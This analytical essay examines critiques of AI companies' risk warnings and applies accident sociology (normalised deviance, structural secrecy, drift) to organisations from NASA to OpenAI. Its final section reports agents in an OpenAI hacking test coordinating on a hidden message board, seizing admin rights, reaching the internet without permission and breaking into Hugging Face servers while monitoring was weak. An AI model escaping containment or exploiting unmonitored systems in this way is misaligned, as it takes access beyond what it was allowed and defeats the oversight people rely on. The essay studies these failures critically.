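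Alexander goes further and argues that the companies' motives are innocent, rejecting suspicions that they talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, distract from present harms, or persuade governments to ban smaller rivals. Alexander first cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe and don't work for a big AI company. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

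Alexander's survey shows that many independent experts worry about extinction, but not that it worries them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and the centralisation of power came second, with 24%. The five-year limit favours nearer dangers, so these results don't contradict Alexander's. They suggest that experts can take catastrophe seriously and still worry about who holds power, which is close to what the critics want.

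Alexander's second argument is that company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, discussed the danger from superintelligence in a 62-page debate with safety researchers in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid a catastrophic arms race. In a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money and win.

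This story makes it hard to believe that talk of catastrophe was simply good for business, since Brockman evidently saw no use for it. It also supports the critics in a way that Alexander doesn't discuss, because by his own account the faction worried about safety usually lost to the faction worried about business. People near the top of OpenAI sincerely feared an arms race, but the company's decisions mostly went against their concerns.

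Alexander's third argument is that a plot of this kind would be incredibly dumb. Swoboda and colleagues explain that it would be risky because frightening the public and politicians is likely to bring more regulation, including regulation of present harms. They add that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril draws the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that tobacco companies sowed doubt about harms while AI companies flood the debate with future risks. If Kayser-Bril is right, the AI industry has discovered a strategy that other dangerous industries overlooked. That is possible, but the comparison alone is not enough evidence for it.

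The events of September 2026 support Alexander, because a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to choose them. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the resigning researcher's posts drew 173 million views. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggests that AI gained more importance for the public in one week than in the previous year. Many legislators also began to call for regulation.

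A campaign against the people giving the warnings began almost at once. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine themes. Some posts called effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. Posts on all nine themes surged right after the resignation. Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

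Johnston admits that well-funded groups also promote the warnings, and that some of the busiest attackers had no known ties to the industry. Johnston's search for particular attacks also can't measure how much of the criticism of AI safety the industry supports. Accounts can post similar things without coordinating, too. Even so, if talk of extinction protected the whole industry, some of its leading investors would have little reason to help discredit such talk.

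Some companies may still find some warnings useful, even sincere ones. Signing a one-sentence statement costs a company almost nothing, whereas a law that let a regulator halt its training runs could cost it billions, so a company might sincerely sign the statement and lobby hard against the law. The suspicion that companies want their rivals banned may also be right in some cases. Johnston notes that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all endorsed ways of pacing AI development. Whether the leading companies would gain depends on the rule. A limit on the most powerful models would give smaller rivals time to catch up, but expensive licences might keep those rivals out.

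A warning can be true even if it benefits the company that gives it. Fire brigades benefit when people fear fires, but fires are still dangerous. The sceptics' position is convenient too, since investors who oppose regulation like to hear that safety researchers are frauds, but this doesn't refute Mulgan, who wants more regulation. People can also use a company's warning against it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* accepts the companies' warning and asks why anyone lets ruthless private firms hold so much power over the future.

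### Dependence on the industry

Safety researchers might neglect to scrutinise companies without anyone planning it, because criticising an employer or funder is risky. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. This complaint differs from Mulgan's. Williams objects to the ties because they make the movement unfit to stop the industry, an objection that would make little sense if the danger were only a diversion.

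Some effective altruists have said much the same. One reader, commenting on the forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, suggested that the movement might have to "set aside our all-too-close ties to the AI industry". Another wrote that the safety community had created the race to build human-level AI, since the front-runners were all AI safety companies, and wondered whether that was a good idea.

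Some of the money comes directly from companies. Loi and colleagues note that OpenAI has offered grants for research on aligning superhuman systems since 2023, and that industry helps fund a British government programme on alignment. They also describe a fellowship, paid for by Open Philanthropy, that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The fellowship shows that a foundation's money can buy access to politicians, but not that industry money keeps safety researchers quiet. Loi and colleagues don't identify any policy that changed because of the fellowship.

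Many people with ties to the AI industry attack it, although the critics' account of dependence implies that they should avoid doing so. Johnston reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed slowing the development of frontier AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center that published the Statement on AI Risk, has written that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe of blissful AIs. These are serious accusations, but they concern how fast the industry is moving or what some of its staff believe. A researcher who can safely say that everyone should slow down may still hesitate to say that a particular manager ignored an alert.

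The best evidence for dependence comes from people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander offers this as proof that the warnings are sincere, and it is good proof. But it also shows that OpenAI had made criticism expensive for departing staff, and the public is much less likely to hear from anyone who signed to keep their shares. That same year, as Swoboda and colleagues recount, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that the company's agreements kept staff from reporting safety risks. OpenAI seems to have wanted less discussion of its dangers in general, which fits the dependence argument and counts against the idea that it was using extinction as a distraction.

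So dependence has more direct support than the other two mechanisms, though the evidence shows pressure on researchers, but not how many gave in. A better test would compare what researchers publish about companies before and after they take industry jobs or grants. Dependence doesn't require talk of extinction. Timnit Gebru studied bias and energy use, and Google, in Leach's account, forced her out after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models. Researchers who have never mentioned extinction can have the same reasons to keep quiet about their employer. Dependence therefore helps explain why company decisions get too little study, but it does little to support the charge that talk of extinction is to blame.

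## How well-meaning organisations drift into unsafe decisions

In several of the best-documented disasters, staff warned of the danger, managers followed the rules, and the organisation went ahead anyway. Fear of an employer can keep staff quiet, but it doesn't explain these decisions. Sociologists have studied such cases since the 1970s and still disagree about whether good management can prevent accidents in complex systems. That disagreement affects how much safety anyone can expect from better-run AI companies.

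### Normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. It broke apart because of a failure in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned that cold could stop the seals from working and advised against launching below 53°F, but the shuttle launched at 36°F.

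The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought the Challenger disaster was a case of misconduct. As she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers" who knew about a flaw and flew anyway. She changed her mind after reading records in the National Archives, which showed that NASA's managers had followed a clear procedure for deciding whether to fly. Engineers could examine the seals only after a flight. Each time they found damage, they worked out a fix, and the shuttle kept returning from its flights.

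Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety norms because nothing has yet gone wrong. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) sets out the steps. The shuttle's design did not allow for eroded seals, so the first erosion breached the specification. Engineers analysed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage. That decision set a precedent, and when erosion happened again they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. As the damage got worse, they expanded their idea of what was normal.

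The Board was investigating a second shuttle, *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. It found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes in the same way. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that makes the comparison, so the chapter is not fully independent confirmation of her theory.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the *Challenger* commission, took a harsher view of the managers. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compared their reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows they may die, whereas NASA's staff sincerely thought each flight was safe. This difference affects which remedies might work, because heavy penalties may deter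 managers who knowingly take risks but do little to deter those who think they are taking none.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker described a similar process, which he called drift into failure. An organisation under steady competitive pressure moves towards the edge of safe operation in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to justify. Feynman found an example in the shuttle's main engines. NASA originally meant to approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. Crews replaced parts so often that NASA began to apply the rule to components instead of whole engines. When turbine blades started to crack, NASA limited them to 1,375 seconds at full power. Engineers had found the earliest cracks at that same running time, so the limit no longer included the factor of two. Finally, officials argued that only a broken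 blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman granted that this last argument might be right, since cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but nobody knew whether they did.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Unlike Vaughan's and Dekker's accounts, Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents doesn't require anyone to misjudge a danger. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains the two properties the theory depends on. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, if its parts can interact in sequences that nobody planned or expected. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another so quickly that there is little chance to intervene. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, and in that sense normal, in a system with both properties. Small faults that are harmless on their own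 will sooner or later combine, and too quickly for the operators to work out what is happening.

An AI agent that runs thousands of commands an hour on a company's network probably has both properties. If Perrow is right, even an honest and careful company would have accidents with such agents, and the remedy would be a simpler or slower system, or no system at all.

Researchers at Berkeley thought this was too gloomy. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews work in extreme conditions and under constant tension between safety and efficiency. The group also studied air traffic control and the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric, whose operations included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant (Psych Safety, *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*). All three ran hazardous,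 complex and tightly coupled technology, yet were much safer than theory predicted. Researchers now call such bodies high-reliability organisations.

The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These are totals rather than rates, so they depend on how much the navy flew, and aircraft and ships also changed a great deal in those six decades. Still, the figures show that an organisation can keep doing something very dangerous and become far safer at it.

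Perrow and the reliability researchers agree that accidents can come from interactions between parts that each work properly. According to *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, they mainly disagree about whether vigilant managers can prevent these accidents by intervening in time. They also disagree about added safeguards. Reliable organisations use a lot of overlap, with several people able to do the same job and check each other's work. Perrow thought that extra controls made a system more complex and created new ways for it to fail. For example, an AI company that uses a second model to monitor the first gains another check, but also another component that can break or that staff can trust too much.

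*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adopts a partial answer from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Added controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system, including its managers and regulators, and keep checking them against it. They do harm when someone adds them without such a model and the system then changes. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it lowers both risk and complexity.

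Both sides are hard to refute. Perrow didn't say how soon an inevitable accident would arrive, so a good safety record can always be put down to luck. The Berkeley group picked organisations already known for their safety, so it couldn't show how many others had the same habits and failed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also argue that the reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. There is further reason for caution with AI, because carrier crews launch and land aircraft day after day and can learn from each small error, whereas frontier developers replace their main product every few months with one whose abilities they are still discovering.

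### Production pressure

Barkett and colleagues look in AI companies for four mechanisms from the literature on normalised deviance. The first is production pressure, the push to deliver on time, which makes every safety check look like a delay. Over time it reverses the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution have to show that going ahead is unsafe, where previously someone had to show that it was safe.

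*Challenger* had already missed several launch dates. On the evening before the flight, 34 people in three places held a telephone conference about the cold that lasted two and a half hours. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineer Roger Boisjoly could say that conditions were moving in a bad direction but had no figures to prove it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers had realised in 1985 that they needed data on cold and erosion, but nobody had made the tests a priority because NASA had already classed the problem as an acceptable risk. The engineers therefore lost the argument because they lacked evidence that the earlier decision had kept them from getting. Thiokol's managers conferred in private, voted without the engineers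 and withdrew the objection.

According to Barkett and colleagues, AI companies face the same pressure more intensely, because a handful of them compete for the lead while the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national security. An evaluation that might delay a release therefore threatens the company's position.

The competition is real, but they also claim that it has already reversed the burden of proof inside the companies. They cite four works for this, three of which appeared between 2014 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. Those works can explain why developers might race, but they can't show how anyone at a frontier developer decided on a release. Minutes of release meetings might show this, but they are not public.

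### False assurance from past success

At the time of the *Challenger* accident, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Feynman noted that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Much of the managers' confidence came from earlier flights that had returned safely despite damaged seals.

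On one of those flights the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a crack appears a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the engineers designed the beam not to crack. The erosion showed that the officials didn't understand the joint, so they couldn't predict how deep the next erosion might go.

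Even a perfect record proves less than people tend to think. Suppose a company has released 20 AI models without a disaster, and that each release carried the same unknown chance of one, *p*. The chance of getting through all 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

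After 20 clean releases, the company can only rule out a chance of disaster above about 14% per release. It would need 299 clean releases to rule out a chance above 1%.

By the same arithmetic, the 24 safe shuttle flights before the loss of *Challenger* gave an upper bound of about 12% on the risk per launch, which was too high to help choose between the managers' estimate and the engineers'. Another 87 missions followed without a major accident before the loss of *Columbia*. Two losses in 113 launches is about 1 in 57, so the engineers had been close and if anything a little optimistic.

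A clean record is weak evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far when they call the inference from past success to safety logically invalid. If the chance of disaster were 5% per release, a company would get through 20 releases without one about 36% of the time. If it were 0.1%, the company would do so about 98% of the time. Someone who began by thinking these two figures equally likely should be about 73% confident in the lower one after 20 releases without a disaster, but most people would want much better odds before a risky release.

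The calculation also assumes that every release is equally risky, but AI models become more capable with each generation. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 1 in 1,000 and grows by 30% with each release, a rate chosen only for illustration. The company would still have about an even chance of 20 clean releases. The 21st would then carry a 19% chance of disaster, which is higher than the bound the clean record seemed to establish. Safeguards may instead improve faster than capabilities, and the risk would then fall. The company can't tell from a count of past releases whether its risk is rising or falling.

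Near misses are more informative. Feynman pointed out that if failure is at all likely, a reasonable number of flights will show problems and near failures long before a catastrophe, as shuttle flights did when their seals eroded. An agent's escape from a test environment, as in the 2026 incident at OpenAI, is a similar near miss for an AI company. Staff can treat it as a warning or take comfort that the company coped.

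Barkett and colleagues cite benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, as evidence that AI companies reason as NASA did. Companies present good scores as evidence of safety, although models that pass have gone on to behave in ways the tests were never meant to detect. Each release without an incident then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. This is plausible, and inferring safety from such a record is a logical mistake. But decision-makers at the companies may not be making that mistake, since they may release a model for other reasons and mention its record only in public.

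### Structural secrecy

Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's ordinary structure keeps information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. This can happen when each team knows only its own part of the work and every report gets shorter on its way up the hierarchy.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate this drift with Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and part of a reactor's core melted. Over the years, operators had handled minor faults with informal workarounds, mostly without reporting them, because they couldn't treat every oddity as a crisis. When the valve stuck, their instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and they based their decisions on a wrong picture of the reactor. On this account, people in the system knew enough to see trouble coming, but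 their knowledge never reached anyone able to act on it.

Perrow used the same accident as his main example, and his explanation fits it at least as well. The operators' immediate problem was that they couldn't see what was happening inside a complicated machine. Earlier reports would have helped only if someone had used them to improve the instruments or the training. Barkett and colleagues reasonably call the two explanations complementary, but a company should put better reporting first if secrecy was the main cause, and simplifying the machine first if Perrow was right.

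*Columbia* is a clearer case of structural secrecy. After the foam strike, a team of engineers wanted better pictures of the wing, but they had grown so discouraged that they left their slide about the pictures out of a presentation. They did say that their analysis of the damage was incomplete and uncertain. The manager who heard the presentation thought the analysis was rigorous, and gave the senior team a short spoken summary that left out the doubts.

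For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues describe a similar separation between safety teams, product teams and leaders, each with its own incentives and information. As evidence, they cite the departures of safety researchers, notably Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders from OpenAI. But Leike, who had been an executive there, complained that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety. That suggests leaders had heard the concerns and chosen differently, which is production pressure. Good evidence of structural secrecy would be a record of how one worrying test result passed from the person who found it to the executive who approved the release, showing what information was lost along the way.

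### Erosion of independent oversight

An independent regulator might catch problems that an organisation has stopped noticing, but Barkett and colleagues argue that regulators and industries tend to grow closer over time, until regulators trust companies instead of checking their work. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019.

When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify the existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The modified plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a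 single sensor. Someone judged each change acceptable. On the two flights that crashed, the sensor data were wrong and the pilots couldn't overcome the software.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to check the design, but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on its behalf. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's successful record in a military tanker, although the system worked differently in the MAX and Boeing didn't tell pilots about key differences.

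The Boeing case is strong evidence that oversight can fail when a company certifies itself, but weaker evidence that well-meaning people drifted into disaster. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities, and Barkett and colleagues write that its engineers knew the risks. Boeing's managers sound more like the calculating ones Vaughan expected to find at NASA than the sincere ones she found.

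Barkett and colleagues think this mechanism may be the most advanced of the four in AI. Frontier developers write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. The expertise needed to check the developers also builds up inside the companies, so outsiders fall further behind each year. Much of this is easy to verify because the developers publish their policies.

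"Erosion" is a misleading word for what is happening to AI oversight, though. The FAA had decades of experience and legal authority to lose, whereas Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI governance as embryonic. Eroding oversight should get weaker with time, but oversight that has barely begun could well get stronger, and the 737 MAX would then be a warning about how not to set up that oversight.

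### How far the analogy holds

Because Barkett and colleagues chose only well-documented disasters, their cases can't show how often the four mechanisms lead to disaster. Commissions of inquiry don't investigate organisations that faced the same pressures but had no accident. The aircraft carriers are an example. Their crews face as much tension between safety and efficiency as anyone, so production pressure alone can't be enough to cause disaster.

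NASA sometimes resisted pressure to keep launching. When engineers found damaged wiring, which could obviously cause the loss of a mission, the agency stopped launches, sometimes for months. It kept flying despite problems with seals and foam because it had classed those problems as routine. This suggests that how an organisation classifies a problem matters more than how much its managers care about safety, and researchers could examine how AI companies classify theirs.

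Barkett and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of 33 studies, which found signs of normalised deviance in all the industries it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review covered studies that had applied the concept, and researchers who look for normalised deviance are likely to report finding it.

Another limit is that AI failures are harder to inspect. An engineer can measure how far a seal has eroded, but when a model does something odd in a test, it is often unclear whether this is a warning or normal behaviour. Barkett and colleagues think this strengthens their case, since people can't correct problems they can't see. But it also makes the theory harder to apply, because deviance can only be identified by comparison with a norm. NASA had specified that the seals should not erode. AI companies often have no such specification, so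 an observer who thinks their standards are slipping has to identify those standards first.

The companies are also more aware of the risk than NASA or Boeing were. They employ safety teams, and some of their leaders warn the public about their own products. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the structure stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to check. NASA's experience after the 1986 Challenger accident supports their reply. NASA knew a lot about its own failings and made many changes to its procedures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers later undid some of those changes, and that making so many had strengthened the belief that the shuttle was safe.

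### A test for drift

One would expect resignations and revised policies at companies whose standards are slipping, but also at companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, Barkett and colleagues propose testing whether revisions to safety policies follow new evidence about risk or competitors' moves. Researchers would code each revision as stricter or looser and place it on a timeline with the new evidence and the competitors' moves. If the companies are learning, the thresholds that trigger safeguards should also become stricter or more precise. If deviance is becoming normal, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more firmly established. Researchers could add former employees' accounts to the timeline as a check.

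The proposal is good because it uses public documents and its results could prove its proposers wrong, but it would be hard to carry out well. Frontier developers release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's release, so timing alone won't prove much. Safety findings and releases also tend to arrive together, because developers test new models just before releasing them. Loosening a rule can also be reasonable, since a company may learn that it had exaggerated a danger. Researchers would need to decide in advance how long after an event a revision counts as a response, and the people who classify the revisions shouldn't know which events preceded them.

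The written policy may also differ from what the company does. A developer could make its policy stricter every year while its managers became more relaxed about exceptions, and the test would count this as learning. At NASA, the drift was visible in waivers and notes from flight reviews, which investigators got only after people had died. Barkett and colleagues have not yet carried out the test.

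### Why nobody can install a safety culture

After an accident, organisations often promise a better safety culture. Kroll and colleagues, who include a researcher at Google, warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install, a comparison they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey. A culture grows out of an organisation's history, its incentives and how power is distributed within it. It affects what people feel entitled to do, but it doesn't do anything by itself. In a good culture, a junior pilot may overrule a senior one when safety requires it. Whether that decision holds depends on the airline having already accepted that it will sometimes lose money this way.

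The same goes for most of the practices that reliable organisations use. One is to appoint a critic who looks for ways a project could fail. In experiments on teams, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or when colleagues saw it as an exercise. Sincere dissent may not be enough either, since the Thiokol engineers were sincere and were still overruled. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need protection, information and real influence over the decision, and that an organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will determine the decision, so that it doesn't have to argue about this each time.

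The risk department at Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that collapsed in 2023, ran a stress test which showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. An audit that checked only for a risk team, a model and a completed test would have missed this. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

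*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies look past written policies. It borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" cultures, marked by blame and denial, through reactive and bureaucratic ones to "generative" cultures, where people look for hidden weaknesses before they cause an accident. The scale gives auditors signs to look for, but a company that knows the questions could learn to answer them in ways that make its culture seem better than it is.

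Kroll and colleagues' argument has a weakness. If every practice works only in a supportive culture, any failed practice can be blamed on the culture, and no result could count against the theory. They do acknowledge that researchers have rarely checked whether safety documentation makes systems safer, and they call for such studies.

They also describe a case in which technology companies did change how they make decisions. Site reliability engineering is the discipline of keeping large online services running. Its main tool is the error budget, an amount of downtime that managers agree in advance to tolerate. Once a service has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features without having to prove that the next one would cause a failure. The burden of proof is then on those who want to launch, as it was at NASA before the schedule slipped. Managers can usually overrule the engineers,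 but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

Error budgets work partly because downtime loses the company money and customers. Kroll and colleagues think a company can bind itself in this way when safety serves its long-term interests. When it doesn't, they argue, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

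## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test case

The sociology of accidents comes from industries whose failures left long public records. AI companies have produced few such records. Probably the most useful so far concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

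Most of what outsiders know about the decisions at OpenAI comes from a technical report the company published on 26 August. OpenAI is therefore the main source on its own conduct, though its critics rely on the report's dates and some of what it disclosed is embarrassing.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) puts the share at 95%.

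### What OpenAI knew and decided

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone. In May, during training, some of them began leaving notes for one another in a software service they shared, and the notes grew into a message board. On 26 May agents also reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some of the unauthorised internet access. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the team did not shut anything down. At the time, OpenAI was training several new research models, one of which later drove the break-in.

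On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run, saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way to move around the network, and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's account doesn't explain why. The staff may have thought the alert was routine, since a hacking test is expected to produce suspicious activity. They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service the day before.

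Nguyen and colleagues make this alert look worse than it was by mentioning, at this point in their chronology, that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives those figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but for 8 to 13 July and for a board that the agents built later. The staff on call in June were looking at activity on a smaller scale.

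The shared service went down late on 4 July because the agents were using it so heavily. On 5 July responders discovered the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. Over the next day they revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. The rebuild also unintentionally wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet.

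According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time, or did not see why it mattered. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that another team had seen it in late May and that the staff on call had seen it in June. This closely fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, because two groups had noticed the board and the people handling the July compromise still lacked the full picture. However, ignorance is also the most forgivable explanation for restarting the tests, so OpenAI has an interest in offering it. Messages between the teams would show whether it is true.

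OpenAI made no decision about the intrusion while it was happening, from 10 to 13 July, because nobody there seems to have noticed it. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after someone had notified the FBI.

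OpenAI's earlier decision about what to monitor best explains this blindness. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. This is consistent with OpenAI's report, which describes the company's monitoring of models' written reasoning as focused mainly on internal coding, not on research. So OpenAI monitored some of its agents less closely in tests where it had also removed safeguards.

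On 19 July another alert led staff to ExploitGym, and this time they began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

OpenAI and its critics date the end of the incident differently. According to OpenAI's summary, the company put its first containment measures in place on 20 July. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first signs to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of the model still running.

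| Date | What OpenAI had stopped | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The ExploitGym evaluation | 55 |
| 23 July | All reported work using the family of research models | 58 |
| 25 July | Training and use of the main model and models derived from it | 60 |
| 29 July | One more copy, which staff had missed | 64 |

All these dates come from OpenAI's report, so the disagreement is about what had to stop for the incident to be over. The hazard mostly ended on 20 July if it was a badly run test, but lasted several days longer if it was the model. Each side uses the date that suits the other's theory. Nguyen and colleagues think investigators should look beyond the model, but they date the end of the incident to when its last copy stopped. They could reasonably reply that losing track of a copy was another management failure.

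### Warnings from staff

Axios concluded that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Better communication between teams might prevent missed signs, but it won't help much with failures to act if the people in charge have heard a warning and decided to carry on.

On 29 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had set aside warnings from two employees. If those warnings reached people who could have acted on them, structural secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns internally before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI had no agents that could break into another company at that time, so those complaints can't have been about this model's behaviour. They make it harder to argue that the company was otherwise secure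 and that its weaknesses in 2026 were an unexpected result of more capable models.

Booth's source described something close to the normalisation of deviance. "Internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", the employee said, and models had escaped before from sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running models or programs safely. Staff always tried to patch the holes, but couldn't guard against everything a creative AI might do. NASA's engineers had dealt with damaged seals in much the same way.

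This comes from one anonymous person, and OpenAI did not always carry on. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it revealed that it had shut down a different model in internal use after that model escaped its sandbox. Nobody outside the company knows why OpenAI stopped then and not on 27 June, and we would probably learn more from comparing the two decisions than from another general account of the company's culture. OpenAI has since fired three researchers who, according to Nguyen and colleagues, had raised alarms about its internal processes.

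The public record contains good evidence of structural secrecy and some evidence of normalisation. But production pressure, the mechanism of drift that critics of AI companies mention most, is hard to find in OpenAI's chronology. OpenAI may well have resumed the tests on 7 July because a release depended on them, but its report doesn't describe any deadline.

### The objection to "rogue"

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's outputs don't show any intent or knowledge of its own, because they result from processes and decisions that people made. OpenAI's managers set the goals and chose the limits. Their Princeton report instead uses the term "AI model hazards" for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which regulators and courts can hold a company accountable. In their view, an investigation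 that begins with the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". The lawyer Klonick (2026) had already argued in July, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, that the real lesson was that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue.

The critics are right to object to the word "rogue". It suggests that the agents suddenly broke away from a company that couldn't have foreseen it, but people at OpenAI had seen agents misusing the shared service in May, June and early July. "Misaligned" describes how a system behaves compared with what its developers intended, and leaves open who is to blame. Even if a company is responsible for an incident, its staff still need to understand what its agents can do. OpenAI's statement that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed" is true, but the company could still have been negligent.

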